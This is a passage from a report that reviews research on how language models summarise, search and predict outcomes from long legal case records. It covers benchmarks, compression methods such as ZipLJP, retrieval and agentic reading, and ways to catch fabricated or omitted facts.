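Unlike Gavel, the test separates the two kinds of error. An answer passes only if it is both accurate, meaning nothing in it contradicts the record, and complete, meaning it contains all the key facts.

| Measure | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | GPT-6.2 Sol, 98.9% | GPT-6.1 Terra, 98.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 96.7% |
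| Complete | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 64.8% | Claude Opus 5.5, 63.3% | Claude Fable 5.1, 61.1% |
| Passed | Claude Fable 5.2, 43.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 41.7% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 41.7% |

The best model failed more than half the questions, and the most accurate models did not give the most complete answers. GPT-6.2 Sol almost never contradicted the record, but it was not among the three models with the highest pass rates, so at most 41.7% of its answers passed. More than half of its answers must have failed without contradicting the record, almost certainly because they left something out. A user who checked every statement in those answers against the record would have found nothing wrong.

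The finding that omission is the main error does not hold for every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave complete answers to 64.8% of the questions but passed only 41.7%, so about 23% of its answers were apparently complete but contradicted the record. Models that include more information also have more chances to get something wrong.

The test supports only limited conclusions about court files. Its records are about as long as those in Gavel's two shortest groups, and are tidy visit summaries instead of original documents. Models have to answer specific questions, not summarise the whole file. Length seems to matter less than difficulty. When Wisedocs mixed irrelevant medical and insurance forms into the records, accuracy fell only slightly, and the effect was largest for smaller models with reasoning switched off. In Wisedocs's own runs, three models graded the answers by majority vote, but they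 compared each one with an answer that people had checked, which makes missing facts much easier to spot.

### Summaries of single judgments

A single judgment is much easier to summarise than a whole case record. Two 2025 studies had people with legal training grade summaries of single judgments, though the models tested were older or much smaller than the commercial models in Gavel.

In *CaseSumm*, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) worked with US Supreme Court opinions. Each opinion has an official summary, called a syllabus, which a lawyer employed by the Court writes and the justices approve. The researchers left out concurrences and dissents, so the texts were short, averaging about 5,000 tokens. Second- and third-year law students read opinions and ranked five unlabelled summaries of each: the syllabus, two others written by people, one by GPT-4 Turbo and one by Mistral 7B, a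 small open model that the researchers had trained on syllabuses.

The students consistently ranked GPT-4's summaries as clearer than the others, and better at including what was relevant and leaving out what was not. They often ranked them above the official syllabus too, but not on factual correctness. Both GPT-4 and Mistral made errors such as citing precedents incorrectly and misstating the facts or the case's path through the courts. Readers can therefore prefer a summary that is less accurate. The study covered only 33 cases. It used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, so a current model is likely to have a lower error rate.

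By contrast, the trained Mistral model did best on most automatic measures of overlap with the syllabus, although its summaries contained fabrications. A summary scores well on these measures if its wording resembles that of a syllabus, and a sentence that names the wrong party can still share nearly all its words with the correct one.

#### German guiding principles

Steffes, Wiedemann and colleagues trained LeoLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write guiding principles, the short statements of law that Germany's Federal Court of Justice often publishes with its judgments (*Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation*, 2025). The model read the court's reasons, which averaged about 6,800 tokens. In one version, the researchers also marked the statutes, court decisions and other legal references in the text. They compared the model with a simple program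 that picked two sentences from each judgment.

Five lawyers and law graduates compared the results for 60 judgments with the court's own principles. Three of them assessed each judgment, and the table shows how often at least two agreed that a summary met the standard.

| Standard | LeoLM | LeoLM with marked references | Two selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every legal point | 10% | 10% | 2% |
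| Covers at least three-quarters of the points | 32% | 42% | 17% |
| Contains only necessary information | 23% | 20% | 2% |
| No error in legal reasoning | 82% | 80% | 85% |

The model left out at least one point in nine summaries out of ten and made a legal error in about two out of ten. The true number of errors must be higher, because the researchers counted only those in the parts of a summary that dealt with the same points as the court's principles. The reviewers also noticed that some summaries cited decisions that do not exist. The standard for completeness, however, was strict, since a summary that covered nine points out of ten still failed.

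Even a summary made up entirely of quotations needs checking. The program that selected sentences could not misquote the court, but the reviewers found legal errors in 15% of its summaries. The researchers suggest that correct sentences can mislead when they are combined without their context.

Small models also have trouble recognising a bad summary of a judgment. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) describes a case in which South Korea's Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because one party had lacked the capacity to make decisions. The Court rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. One model, A.X 3.1 Light, accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court had upheld the lower court's reasoning. Another, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted a summary that left out why the Supreme Court disagreed and what evidence showed the lack of capacity. That summary gave the right outcome, so someone who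 knew only the outcome would not have noticed the omissions.

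## Predicting outcomes from long case facts

In legal judgment prediction, researchers remove the outcome from a judgment and ask a model to predict it from the facts. In criminal cases, the model has to give the statutory provision, the charge and the prison term. CAIL2018, the Chinese dataset mentioned earlier, has labels for all three across more than 2.6 million cases, according to *One Law, Many Languages* (2023). In Swiss and Indian datasets, the model only has to predict which of two outcomes the court reached.

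### What a prediction score measures

A prediction counts as correct if it matches what the court decided. If the court wrongly convicted someone, a model that reaches the right legal answer is marked wrong. The score therefore measures agreement with past judgments, not legal correctness.

The facts also usually come from the judgment. The court writes them when it already knows the result, so it has probably kept the details that matter and dropped many that don't. Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022), in *ClassActionPrediction*, used a more realistic input, the complaints that plaintiffs file at the start of US class actions. Human experts predicted the outcome correctly 53% of the time, and an older model reached 63% even though it read only the first 2,048 tokens of each complaint. The Chinese scores below are often above 90% for charges, and court-written facts probably explain part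 of that gap.

Most datasets also contain only convictions. *Beyond Guilt* points out that the usual set-up gives every defendant a charge, whatever the facts. The paper added innocent verdicts to three existing datasets, and even the best legal models then had an F1 below 0.3.

### More of the facts, or a longer case

Lou and colleagues, who developed ZipLJP, gave a model increasing amounts of the case facts, from 500 tokens to 8,000, and scored its predictions of the charge and the provision. Accuracy generally rose with more text, but beyond about 6,000 tokens it improved only marginally or dipped slightly.

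The short inputs in the experiment are incomplete cases, so the curve does not show a model getting worse on long cases. A model that receives only the first 500 tokens of a burglary case may do badly because the text stops before saying what was stolen. Testing whether long cases are harder would require padding or a comparison of whole cases, the two designs described earlier.

The flat part of the curve may also simply reflect the length of the cases. Lou and colleagues do not name the dataset, but the average description in MultiLJP, the longer of their two datasets, is about 1,800 tokens. If they used MultiLJP, most cases would have ended well before 6,000 tokens, and raising the limit further would have added text to only a few.

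Lou and colleagues explain the flattening with information theory. Mutual information, written I, measures how much reading a text reduces uncertainty about something else, here the outcome L. If X is the set of sentences already supplied and S is one more, then

I(X ∪ {S}; L) ≥ I(X; L)

An extra sentence cannot reduce the information available. Lou and colleagues also argue that each new sentence adds less than the one before, but this is more an assumption than a proof, since they rank the sentences by relevance and take lower-ranked ones to carry less information.

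The inequality implies that a perfect reader would never do worse with more of the facts, so if the dip is real, it must come from how the model uses the text. Distractors and dilution are obvious possible causes. But the dip is slight and reported without a margin of error, so it could also be chance.

### Keeping the sentences closest to the law

ZipLJP shortens the facts before the model reads them. It works in five steps.

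1. It splits the description into sentences.
2. A small embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, processes each sentence and each provision that defines a crime.
3. It scores each sentence by how close its vector is to those of the provisions.
4. It keeps the top-scoring sentences. Lou and colleagues settled on 20%.
5. A language model reads only those sentences and fills in the blanks of a fixed conclusion, which names the article, the crime and the number of months in prison.

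The main comparison is with the same model, Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the task) on the full text. The table gives percentages for both datasets.

| Measure | CAIL2018, full text | CAIL2018, ZipLJP | MultiLJP, full text | MultiLJP, ZipLJP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, accuracy | 74.1 | 87.7 | 85.4 | 91.7 |
| Charge, macro-F1 | 78.6 | 85.7 | 65.2 | 79.2 |
| Provision, accuracy | 74.0 | 88.5 | 87.7 | 93.6 |
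| Prison term, accuracy | 32.0 | 63.9 | 32.0 | 64.5 |
| Prison term, macro-F1 | 31.3 | 36.1 | 31.3 | 55.0 |

These gains look too large. The full-text model has exactly the same prison-term scores on two very different datasets, which suggests a copying error. Four other models that Lou and colleagues fine-tuned on the full text scored between 51% and 60% on prison terms, far above the 32% here. In a later paper, discussed below, the same team reports that full-text Qwen2-7B scored 90.4% on MultiLJP charges and 54.8% on prison terms. Against those figures, ZipLJP's lead shrinks to 1.3 points on charges and 9.7 on prison terms.

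Another of the team's experiments also suggests that shortening the text doesn't explain most of the lead in the table. The team varied the share of sentences ZipLJP kept on MultiLJP from 5% to 100%. Scores were low when it kept less than 20% and similarly high at larger shares, including 100%. The fixed conclusion, or other differences in training, may account for some of the lead. The experiment is better evidence that a model can predict the recorded outcome about as well from a fifth of the sentences, which saves computing time.

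Across the four other models, both datasets and all the measures, 13 of 48 scores were also lower with ZipLJP than with the full text. Llama 3 8B's macro-F1 on MultiLJP charges fell from 63.0 to 60.0, and its prison-term accuracy on CAIL2018 fell from 57.8% to 55.1%. Results also depended heavily on the embedding model. With Legal-BERT, charge accuracy on MultiLJP was 75.5%, ten points below the full-text figure in the table.

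### Letting the case decide how much to keep

A fixed 20% is too much for a case with one relevant paragraph and too little for a case with many. In Lou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, the same team replaced it with a method they call knowledge-aware compression. First, a small classifier picks the three provisions most likely to apply. The system then takes the official interpretation of each provision and scores every sentence of the facts against it. Finally, it looks for the cut-off that best separates the high-scoring sentences from the low-scoring ones, using a formula that engineers originally developed for separating light from dark in images:

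separation = ω₀ × ω₁ × (μ₀ − μ₁)²

Here ω₀ and ω₁ are the shares of sentences below and above the cut-off, and μ₀ and μ₁ are their average scores. Suppose five sentences score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. A cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.75)², or 0.073. A cut-off between 0.7 and 0.8 gives 0.036, so the system uses the first cut-off and keeps the last two sentences. It repeats this for each of the three provisions and combines the results.

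On MultiLJP, the method kept about 16% of the text. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2-7B.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Full text | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiLJP | charge | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| MultiLJP | prison term | 54.8% | 64.5% |
| European Court of Human Rights | articles of the Convention violated | 63.0% | 73.3% |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court, in German | which of two outcomes | 71.2% | 74.7% |
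| US Supreme Court | area of law | 71.5% | 75.0% |

The last row reports subject classification, not outcome prediction. The model reads the Court's opinion, which may already state the result. In one of the paper's examples, about an Oklahoma law that favoured local coal, the method kept the sentence saying that the law was invalid.

All six models the team fine-tuned improved on every measure, a more consistent result than ZipLJP's. But on MultiLJP, the one dataset both papers share, the new method is no more accurate than ZipLJP. With Qwen2-7B, the two methods are within a point of each other on charges and provisions and identical on prison-term accuracy. The new method's main advantage there is that nobody has to choose the percentage in advance. It also cuts training time from 5.1 hours per pass through the data with the full text to 2.5.

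Lou and colleagues also sorted the test cases in the other three datasets by length. Compression made little difference on shorter documents and helped more on longer ones. The largest gain in accuracy was 32 points on the European cases, 28 on the US opinions and 33.3 on the Swiss ones. The Swiss figure is weak evidence, because one extra correct answer in a group of three cases would produce the same gain. The general pattern is more believable and agrees with the padding experiments described earlier.

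The method depends on its first step, which included the right provision among its three candidates in 95.4% of the MultiLJP cases. In the other 4.6%, the system chose its sentences by comparing the facts only with the wrong provisions.

### The longest 5% of cases

*RLJP* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a system's accuracy falls on long criminal cases, which neither compression paper does. Its system, also called RLJP, has a language model write formal rules such as "if these facts hold, this charge follows", based on past cases with the same outcome. It then tests the rules on similar cases with different outcomes and revises them. To predict the outcome of a new case, a small model proposes ten candidate answers and a language model checks each against its rule. When the facts are very long, a model summarises them first.

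The researchers tested RLJP and an earlier system, PLJP, on two Chinese datasets and on a subset of each that they describe as the longest 5% of cases. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and task | PLJP, all cases | PLJP, longest | RLJP, all cases | RLJP, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018, provision | 87.1 | 28.1 | 91.3 | 79.3 |
| CAIL2018, charge | 95.0 | 40.9 | 96.0 | 91.7 |
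| CAIL2018, prison term | 48.7 | 12.3 | 54.7 | 35.1 |
| CJO22, provision | 94.2 | 38.9 | 94.6 | 41.7 |
| CJO22, charge | 94.2 | 42.6 | 96.1 | 97.7 |
| CJO22, prison term | 43.5 | 23.3 | 48.5 | 31.7 |

Across all cases, PLJP and RLJP are almost equally accurate at naming the charge. On the longest cases, PLJP gets more than half of the charges wrong, while RLJP's accuracy barely changes. A court that compared only the overall scores would miss this difference.

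The cause may be complexity rather than length. The long cases in CAIL2018 average only about 1,150 words by the paper's count, which is short for any current model. Longer descriptions may involve more events, defendants or offences, any of which makes the law harder to apply. Zhang and colleagues describe these cases as complex but did not separate complexity from length.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The long subsets have 7,499 cases from CAIL2018, which is 9% of that dataset, and 83 cases from CJO22. Those 83 cases average 10,816 words, so together they would contain more words than the paper's average implies for all 1,698 cases in CJO22. The two averages may use different units. It is also odd that RLJP names the right charge in 98% of the long CJO22 cases but the right provision in only 42%, because the provision normally defines the charge. PLJP's performance falls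 so far that these problems don't cast doubt on the drop itself, but its exact size is uncertain.

### What a selection can lose

ZipLJP and knowledge-aware compression both keep the sentences that most resemble the definition of a crime. This is a sensible way to find evidence for a charge, but it may miss evidence against it.

In a hypothetical case, Zhao breaks Sun's arm with an iron bar, and the case description has ten sentences. ZipLJP would keep two, probably those describing the blow and the injury, because both closely match the provision on intentional injury. It would probably drop the sentence saying that Zhao had backed up against a locked door and had nowhere to go, which may decide whether this was self-defence but does not resemble the definition of any crime. It would probably also drop the sentence saying that Zhao called the police and waited for them, which could reduce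 the punishment. The model that makes the prediction would then receive a short, clear account of an assault, with no sign that anything was missing.

Some helpful sentences would survive by chance. If Sun had broken into Zhao's home, the sentence saying so might match the provision on burglary, and ZipLJP would then keep it because it compares the facts with every charge. Knowledge-aware compression compares the facts with only three charges, so it would be more likely to drop the sentence.

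The tests in these papers could hardly detect the loss of a defence. If every defendant in a dataset was convicted, a system could delete all evidence of self-defence without lowering its score. Losing mitigating facts should at least lower prison-term scores, and there is weak evidence of this. With the four other models that Lou and colleagues tested on CAIL2018, ZipLJP lowered five of eight prison-term scores, all by less than three points, but only three of 16 scores for charges and provisions.

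Lou and colleagues tested whether the selected sentences matter by removing the top-scoring text and keeping the rest, and performance fell. But this does not show that discarding the other sentences is harmless in every case. An obvious improvement, which neither paper tests, would be to add the rules on self-defence, surrender and other mitigating circumstances to the provisions used for comparison. Both papers advise against using their systems to replace judges, and the law also limits automated decisions.

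### Drafting the reasoning and the result

In a newer kind of test, a model writes the rest of the judgment. *JuDGE* limited the facts to 1,000 characters. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used longer inputs, averaging 2,563 characters, from 3,462 Chinese judgments dated 2019 to 2024 (1,650 civil, 1,022 criminal and 790 administrative). Each model received the header, the parties' positions and the court's findings of fact, and had to write the reasoning and the result. Another model, Qwen3-Plus, then extracted the charges, amounts and other elements from each draft, and software compared most of these elements with the real judgment. The extraction was 99.4% accurate in a check of 5,000 items.

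The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for three of the nine models.

| Element of the judgment | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal: charges | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.974 |
| Criminal: any mitigating circumstance | 0.974 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Criminal: length of sentence | 0.786 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
| Criminal: repeat offender or not | 0.753 | 0.717 | 0.704 |
| Criminal: provisions cited | 0.746 | 0.642 | 0.677 |
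| Criminal: fine | 0.611 | 0.574 | 0.577 |
| Civil: claims upheld, partly upheld or rejected | 0.828 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Civil: amounts owed | 0.758 | 0.747 | 0.747 |
| Civil: provisions cited | 0.595 | 0.465 | 0.442 |
| Administrative: amounts owed | 0.441 | 0.429 | 0.368 |

The charge scores are high partly because the input contains the prosecution's charge, and a model that repeats it will usually agree with the court. The mitigation score is also generous. It covers only whether the court recognised at least one mitigating circumstance, so a draft that mentions a confession but overlooks the victim's forgiveness gets full credit.

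The scores for sentences, fines and payments measure how close the predicted amount is to the real one, not the percentage of correct answers. For a predicted amount a and a real amount b, the score is 1 − |a − b| / max(a, b). If the court imposed ten months and the model predicted eight, the score is 0.8. If the model predicted twelve, it is 0.83, so an overestimate scores slightly higher than an underestimate of the same size. Gemini's 0.611 for fines is about the score for predicting 6,100 yuan when the court imposed 10,000.

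Drafts were least reliable on the parts of a judgment that must be exact. Even the best model had an F1 of about 0.6 for the provisions cited in civil cases, so a judge would have to check every citation and probably add some. Civil cases may also be harder because the model must work out what the parties disagree about. In tests on 1,000 Chinese civil cases, Hu, Yang and colleagues (*To Judge or Not to Judge*, 2026) found that models failed to use the central point in dispute, even after fine-tuning.

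*ChJGBench* provides little evidence on long cases. Its inputs average about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, and Hu and colleagues do not report scores by length. The models also start from facts that a court has already established, while a judge has to establish them from the evidence. Hu and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule out that the models' training data included some of the judgments. If it did, the scores are more likely to be too high than too low.

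## Splitting, searching and checking long records

ZipLJP and its successor shorten a case by keeping the sentences closest to the law. Someone working with a whole case record usually has more general options. They can give the model everything at once, or split the record into pieces that the model reads one at a time (chunking). They can also search the record and give the model only the passages found (retrieval), or give the model tools for searching and reading and let it decide where to look.

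| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reading | Every document at once | An answer, with or without references | The full record for each question | The record may not fit; the model overlooks or confuses passages |
| Chunking | One piece at a time, plus notes so far | Notes that grow with each piece | Every piece, plus the notes, for each question | Early mistakes stay in the notes |
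| Retrieval | A few passages picked by a search | An answer drawn from those passages | Small, after indexing the record once | The model never receives what the search missed |
| Stepwise reading | Search results and pages the model requests | An answer, often with notes on where each fact came from | Often fewer tokens, but many calls and a longer wait | The model stops looking too soon |

### Reading the whole record

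A model given the whole record receives everything in it, including any exception to a rule and any order that reversed an earlier one. Its errors are the reading errors described in earlier sections.

The cost grows with the number of questions. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 extracted their 26 checklist items more accurately when they asked about one item at a time, which meant sending the whole record 26 times. Developers reduce this cost by charging less for text their systems have just processed. The discount was 90% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol in September 2026, according to *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026).

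Researchers disagree about whether the extra expense of reading a whole record improves accuracy. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) summarizes earlier comparisons as finding that reading the whole text works better when resources permit and that retrieval costs less, but notes that recent studies contradict one another.

### Reading in chunks

Dou and colleagues also tried chunking, splitting each record into pieces of 16,000 tokens and giving them to a model in chronological order. For each checklist item, the model received the next piece along with the values it had already recorded, and kept those values or added new ones.

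Recall was on average 28.2 points higher than in the summaries by the top five commercial models. The gain was smallest for basic facts such as the filing date (13.9 points) and largest for settlements (36.6) and related cases (45.9), which the summaries had mostly left out. Settlements tend to appear only once or twice, near the end of a record, so a method that reads every page has an advantage in finding them.

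The comparison is uneven because it sets a list against a summary. A list can be as long as it needs to be, but a summary has to be readable, and the models' summaries averaged between about 500 and 950 words. A model may have identified a settlement but left it out of its summary. The chunking method also used a separate question for each of the 26 items, whereas the summarising models received all 26 definitions in one prompt and wrote a single text. Some of the 28 points must come from these differences rather than from reading in pieces.

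Recall also doesn't count wrong additions, and chunking produced many. On a score that counts both kinds of error, the best chunking run scored 38.8, while GPT-4.1 scored 46.9 reading the whole record. Dou and colleagues attribute this to errors that persist from one piece to the next. Suppose a plaintiff's motion proposes a former prison governor as monitor, and the model records the name as the court's monitor. If the court never appoints anyone, no later piece contradicts the entry, so it remains at the end.

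Zhang and colleagues, who developed SCOUT, also tested a method that reads in segments and updates a running memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 53.3% of the law questions in their *LooGLE v2* sample with this method, compared with 62.0% when it read each document in one piece. Chunking therefore seems best suited to listing everything that might matter, which a person or another program then checks.

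### Searching first

Retrieval systems usually divide the documents into short passages and store a vector for each, as ZipLJP does with sentences. The system turns the question into a vector and gives the model the passages whose vectors are closest. Some systems also match words. Retrieval greatly reduces the amount of text the model has to process. In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), a study of questions about credit card agreements, the model received eight passages of at most 900 tokens each, or about 7,000 tokens per question.

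A search for the passages closest to a question may miss the one that settles it. Suppose a court blocks a policy in March with a 40-page order, and in September an appeal court issues two sentences: "The order of 3 March is vacated. The case is remanded." A lawyer asks whether the policy is still blocked. The search returns ten passages from the March order, which discusses the policy on every page, and none from the September order, which doesn't mention the policy. The model wrongly answers yes, quoting the March order accurately.

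#### What a missed passage costs

The best measured legal example is *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026). It has 532 questions based on Canadian decisions, with reference answers written by law students and a paralegal. The systems had to find the relevant decisions among 588. Imperfect searching lowered the accuracy of a Gemini model's answers from 0.58, when it received the right decisions, to 0.43, when it received the search results.

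The top ten results from the best of 46 search set-ups included 46% of the decisions that the reference answers relied on. Matching words alone (BM25) found 19%. For a question from someone whose former partner kept entering their home uninvited, two systems returned a murder case in which the police had entered the suspect's home without permission. Both involve unwanted entry, but the parties and the legal issue are different.

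The 46% figure is somewhat harsh, because several decisions can support the same answer. Experts who reviewed the results for 30 questions found that some of the decisions marked as wrong were relevant. Even with the right decisions, accuracy was only 0.58, so better searching would not have fixed most of the errors. The task also involved searching a library of separate cases, whereas the documents in a single case record concern the same parties and dispute, which probably makes them harder to tell apart.

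#### Exceptions

Retrieval scored slightly worse than no retrieval on the credit card agreements. The researchers inspected the errors and found that the retrieved passages often lacked a condition, an exception or a rule from another section that the answer depended on. The loss was small, but contracts are shorter than case records, so there was less text to miss.

How a system splits the text affects what it retrieves. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) compared ways of dividing Germany's Civil Code and found that keeping the code's own sections and subsections worked best. Grouping provisions by theme did worse because a single vector then represented several provisions, which might include both a rule and its exception. None of the methods followed cross-references, so a section that relied on a definition elsewhere was retrieved without it. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems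 for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) describes a related risk, that a search can return the right clause from the wrong contract.

A question that needs two passages is harder than one that needs one, because the search must find both. If a search finds each passage 80% of the time, and the two are independent, it finds both 64% of the time. The figure for a rule and its exception could be higher or lower, depending on whether they are next to each other or in different documents.

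#### Later changes

Similarity search also doesn't account for time. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested questions about statutes that legislators had since amended. Its system worked out the relevant date from the question and searched only the versions in force on that date. Accuracy fell substantially without this filter, but the choice between two search methods made no significant difference.

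A date filter is harder to build for a case record than for statutes. Statutes have official dates of validity, but nothing in the March order shows that a court later vacated it. Someone would have to link each order to those that changed it, or at least set the system to return the most recent orders along with the most similar passages.

Retrieval has changed the kind of mistake lawyers should expect. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that used retrieval, and found that they hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. That study is two years old, and current tools are probably better. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), older systems invented citations, while systems with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete. These errors are harder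 to spot, because a lawyer who looks up the citation will find a real document.

### Searching and reading in steps

In stepwise reading, the model runs a search, looks at the results, and decides what to read or search for next. When the September order refers to "the order of 3 March", the model can look up that order, which it cannot do with a single search.

#### Gavel-Agent

Dou and colleagues built Gavel-Agent to extract the 26 checklist items directly from case records. It gives a model six tools:

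- list the documents, with the type and length of each;
- read part of a document, up to 10,000 tokens at a time;
- search one or more documents for a text pattern, which returns each match with 100 to 1,000 tokens around it;
- look up the values recorded so far for any item;
- add values to an item;
- replace an item's values, either to correct them or to mark the item "Not Applicable".

For every value it records, the model must also quote the source's exact words, name the document and give the place in it. For a filing date, the notes would contain the date, the sentence that gives it and a pointer to the complaint.

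The system also keeps the model's input short. An ordinary agent adds each search result to a growing conversation, which after 50 steps can be as long as the record itself. Gavel-Agent instead rebuilds the input after every step from the model's instructions, a catalogue of what it has already explored, a summary of its notes and a history of up to 100 actions. Only the five latest actions appear in full, and each earlier one is reduced to a short entry such as "read 3,000 tokens".

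The researchers compared the methods on 40 cases, using checklists that people wrote from the experts' summaries. The token counts for whole reading and chunking are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Method | Model | Score | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | GPT-4.1 | 46.9 | about 4.4 million |
| Gavel-Agent, one agent per item | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 43.5 | 2.8 million |
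| Chunks of 16,000 tokens | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 38.8 | 6.1 to 6.8 million |
| The expert's summary instead of the record | GPT-5 | 72.2 | not comparable |

The paper's introduction reports that Gavel-Agent uses 36 to 54% fewer tokens, while the results section reports 36% fewer than reading the record whole and 59% fewer than chunking. Both sections compare it with methods that read the record 26 times. A single reading that asked for everything at once would use about 170,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what Gavel-Agent used, but would be less accurate than 26 separate readings. Gavel-Agent saves tokens for someone with one question about one record, but not for someone who wants a general overview.

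Gavel-Agent's accuracy is most fairly compared with that of chunking, because both used the same small open model. Gavel-Agent scored 4.7 points higher. It scored 3.4 points lower than whole reading, but that gap could come from the method or from the weaker model. Dou and colleagues did not run Gavel-Agent on the strongest commercial models because of the cost.

All three methods scored far below the 72.2 that GPT-5 got from the experts' summaries, but the gap makes them look less accurate than they are. As with the summary scores, a true fact that the expert left out counts as an error. GPT-5 also produced the first version of the reference lists, which favours GPT-5.

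Gavel-Agent had higher precision but lower recall than the other methods, so what it reported was more often right, but it missed more. Splitting the work helped. A single agent responsible for all 26 items did poorly and averaged only 19 actions per case, while 26 agents with one item each took about 164.

#### Results with stronger models

SCOUT, which also works from notes tied to their place in the text, comes closer to matching a top model that reads the whole text. On the law questions in *LooGLE v2*, its score with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was within a point of Gemini 3 Pro's. Across all the questions, it used about 30,000 tokens per question, while Gemini used 274,000. When Zhang and colleagues made the model answer from its whole history of searches instead of its notes, overall accuracy fell by 7.7 points. Removing only the notes' references to the source lowered accuracy by 2.7 points,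 which could be chance.

In November 2026 Belcak and colleagues published a broader test with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. They put each long input into text files, which the models searched for words and read in short extracts. If the conversation grew too long, the model wrote down what it still needed and started afresh. Compared with reading the whole input, this method changed Opus's accuracy by -0.4 to +40.0 points and GPT's by +1.0 to +30.9 across seven collections of long-input tasks, one of which includes legal cases. The researchers conclude that these tasks don't need long contexts.

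I would not carry the largest gains over to case files.

The four collections built around hidden facts suit a word search. Opus can take in only 200,000 tokens, and some inputs ran to a million, so part of its gain may come from inputs that did not fit. The savings, estimated at 4 to 233 times, assume that the price per token falls with the length of the input, but customers usually pay a flat rate.

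Stepwise reading has its own limits. Zhang and colleagues note that SCOUT takes longer per question than a single reading, starts over with each new question, and suits questions whose answer lies in a small part of the text. They have not tested it on questions where most of the text matters, such as whether the witnesses' accounts are consistent. Word searches also depend on guessing the court's vocabulary. An agent that searches only for "overturned" and "reversed" will miss "vacated".

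### Copying out the evidence first

Du and colleagues, whose padding experiments showed that length alone can lower accuracy, also proposed a remedy in which the model first copies out everything in the input that is relevant to the question. The model then answers in a new conversation that contains only the copied text and the question.

They tested it on Mistral-7B with school mathematics problems, using unrelated essays as padding. With 26,250 tokens of padding, accuracy was 35.5% when the model answered directly and 66.7% with the remedy. Shortening the input explains only part of this gain, because the remedy also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no padding to remove. GPT-4o gained less. On two question-answering tasks of up to 128,000 tokens, its largest improvement was four points, and it did not improve on the easier task at the full length.

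The remedy works only if the copying step finds all the relevant evidence, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that this is already hard in many real tasks. They left small open models out of the question-answering test because those models failed to find the evidence and then did worse than when they answered directly. In the invented lawsuit above, a model that copied out the March order but not the September one would answer wrongly from a short, misleading text. The copied text is at least short enough for a lawyer to check against the record.

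### Which checks catch which errors

Requiring a model to quote the record and give the location of each quotation is a good way to check for fabrication. If a model reports a fine of HK$50,000 and quotes the sentence that imposes it, a program can search the record for that sentence and flag the answer if it isn't there. A similar comparison caught nearly all the fabricated citations in the Italian tax judgments.

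A genuine quotation can still mislead because it may come from a dissent, the losing party's argument or an order that a court later vacated. A program that only matches text will accept all three, so someone has to open the document to see who is speaking, and then look for anything later on the same point.

Quotations don't help a reader find omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to check. Models are poor at noticing gaps too. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71%, even though the inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, three weaker or similar models scored at least 86%. Fu and colleagues suspect that attention is the cause,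 since a removed line leaves no key for a query to match. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when they put a marker where each line had been, but a person checking a real summary doesn't know where to put the markers.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same imbalance when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. Three Qwen2.5 models detected 71 to 86% of wrong entries. The two smaller models detected 10 to 15% of missing entries. The largest detected 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions per complete list.

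Finding an omission therefore takes a second search of the record, and it works better with specific questions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this on clinical notes by having a model list the facts in the original conversation and then check whether each one appeared in the note, instead of asking whether anything was missing. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another did both steps in a single request, catching 36.9% and wrongly flagging 6.2%. Both were clearly better than an open question but still missed most of the faulty notes. They failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, for example in a conclusion that cites a finding the note no longer records.

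A lawyer checking a summary can start with the court's docket and Gavel's 26 items, which make a better list than a model would produce. The docket is the court's official register of filings and orders and shows the date of every order. Gavel's items cover most of what a summary of a lawsuit should contain. Comparing each order on the docket with the summary takes a few minutes and doesn't rely on a model to find gaps. In the Texas immigration case described earlier, this check would have shown that the expert's summary stopped before the order of 16 July.

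## How courts use AI on long files, and what is known of its accuracy

Courts in several countries already use language models on case documents, but they have published very little about the models' accuracy, and apparently nothing about how it changes with document length. The closest figure comes from a British government department's pilot, in which specialists rejected 9% of AI summaries of asylum interviews as inaccurate or incomplete.

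### England and Wales

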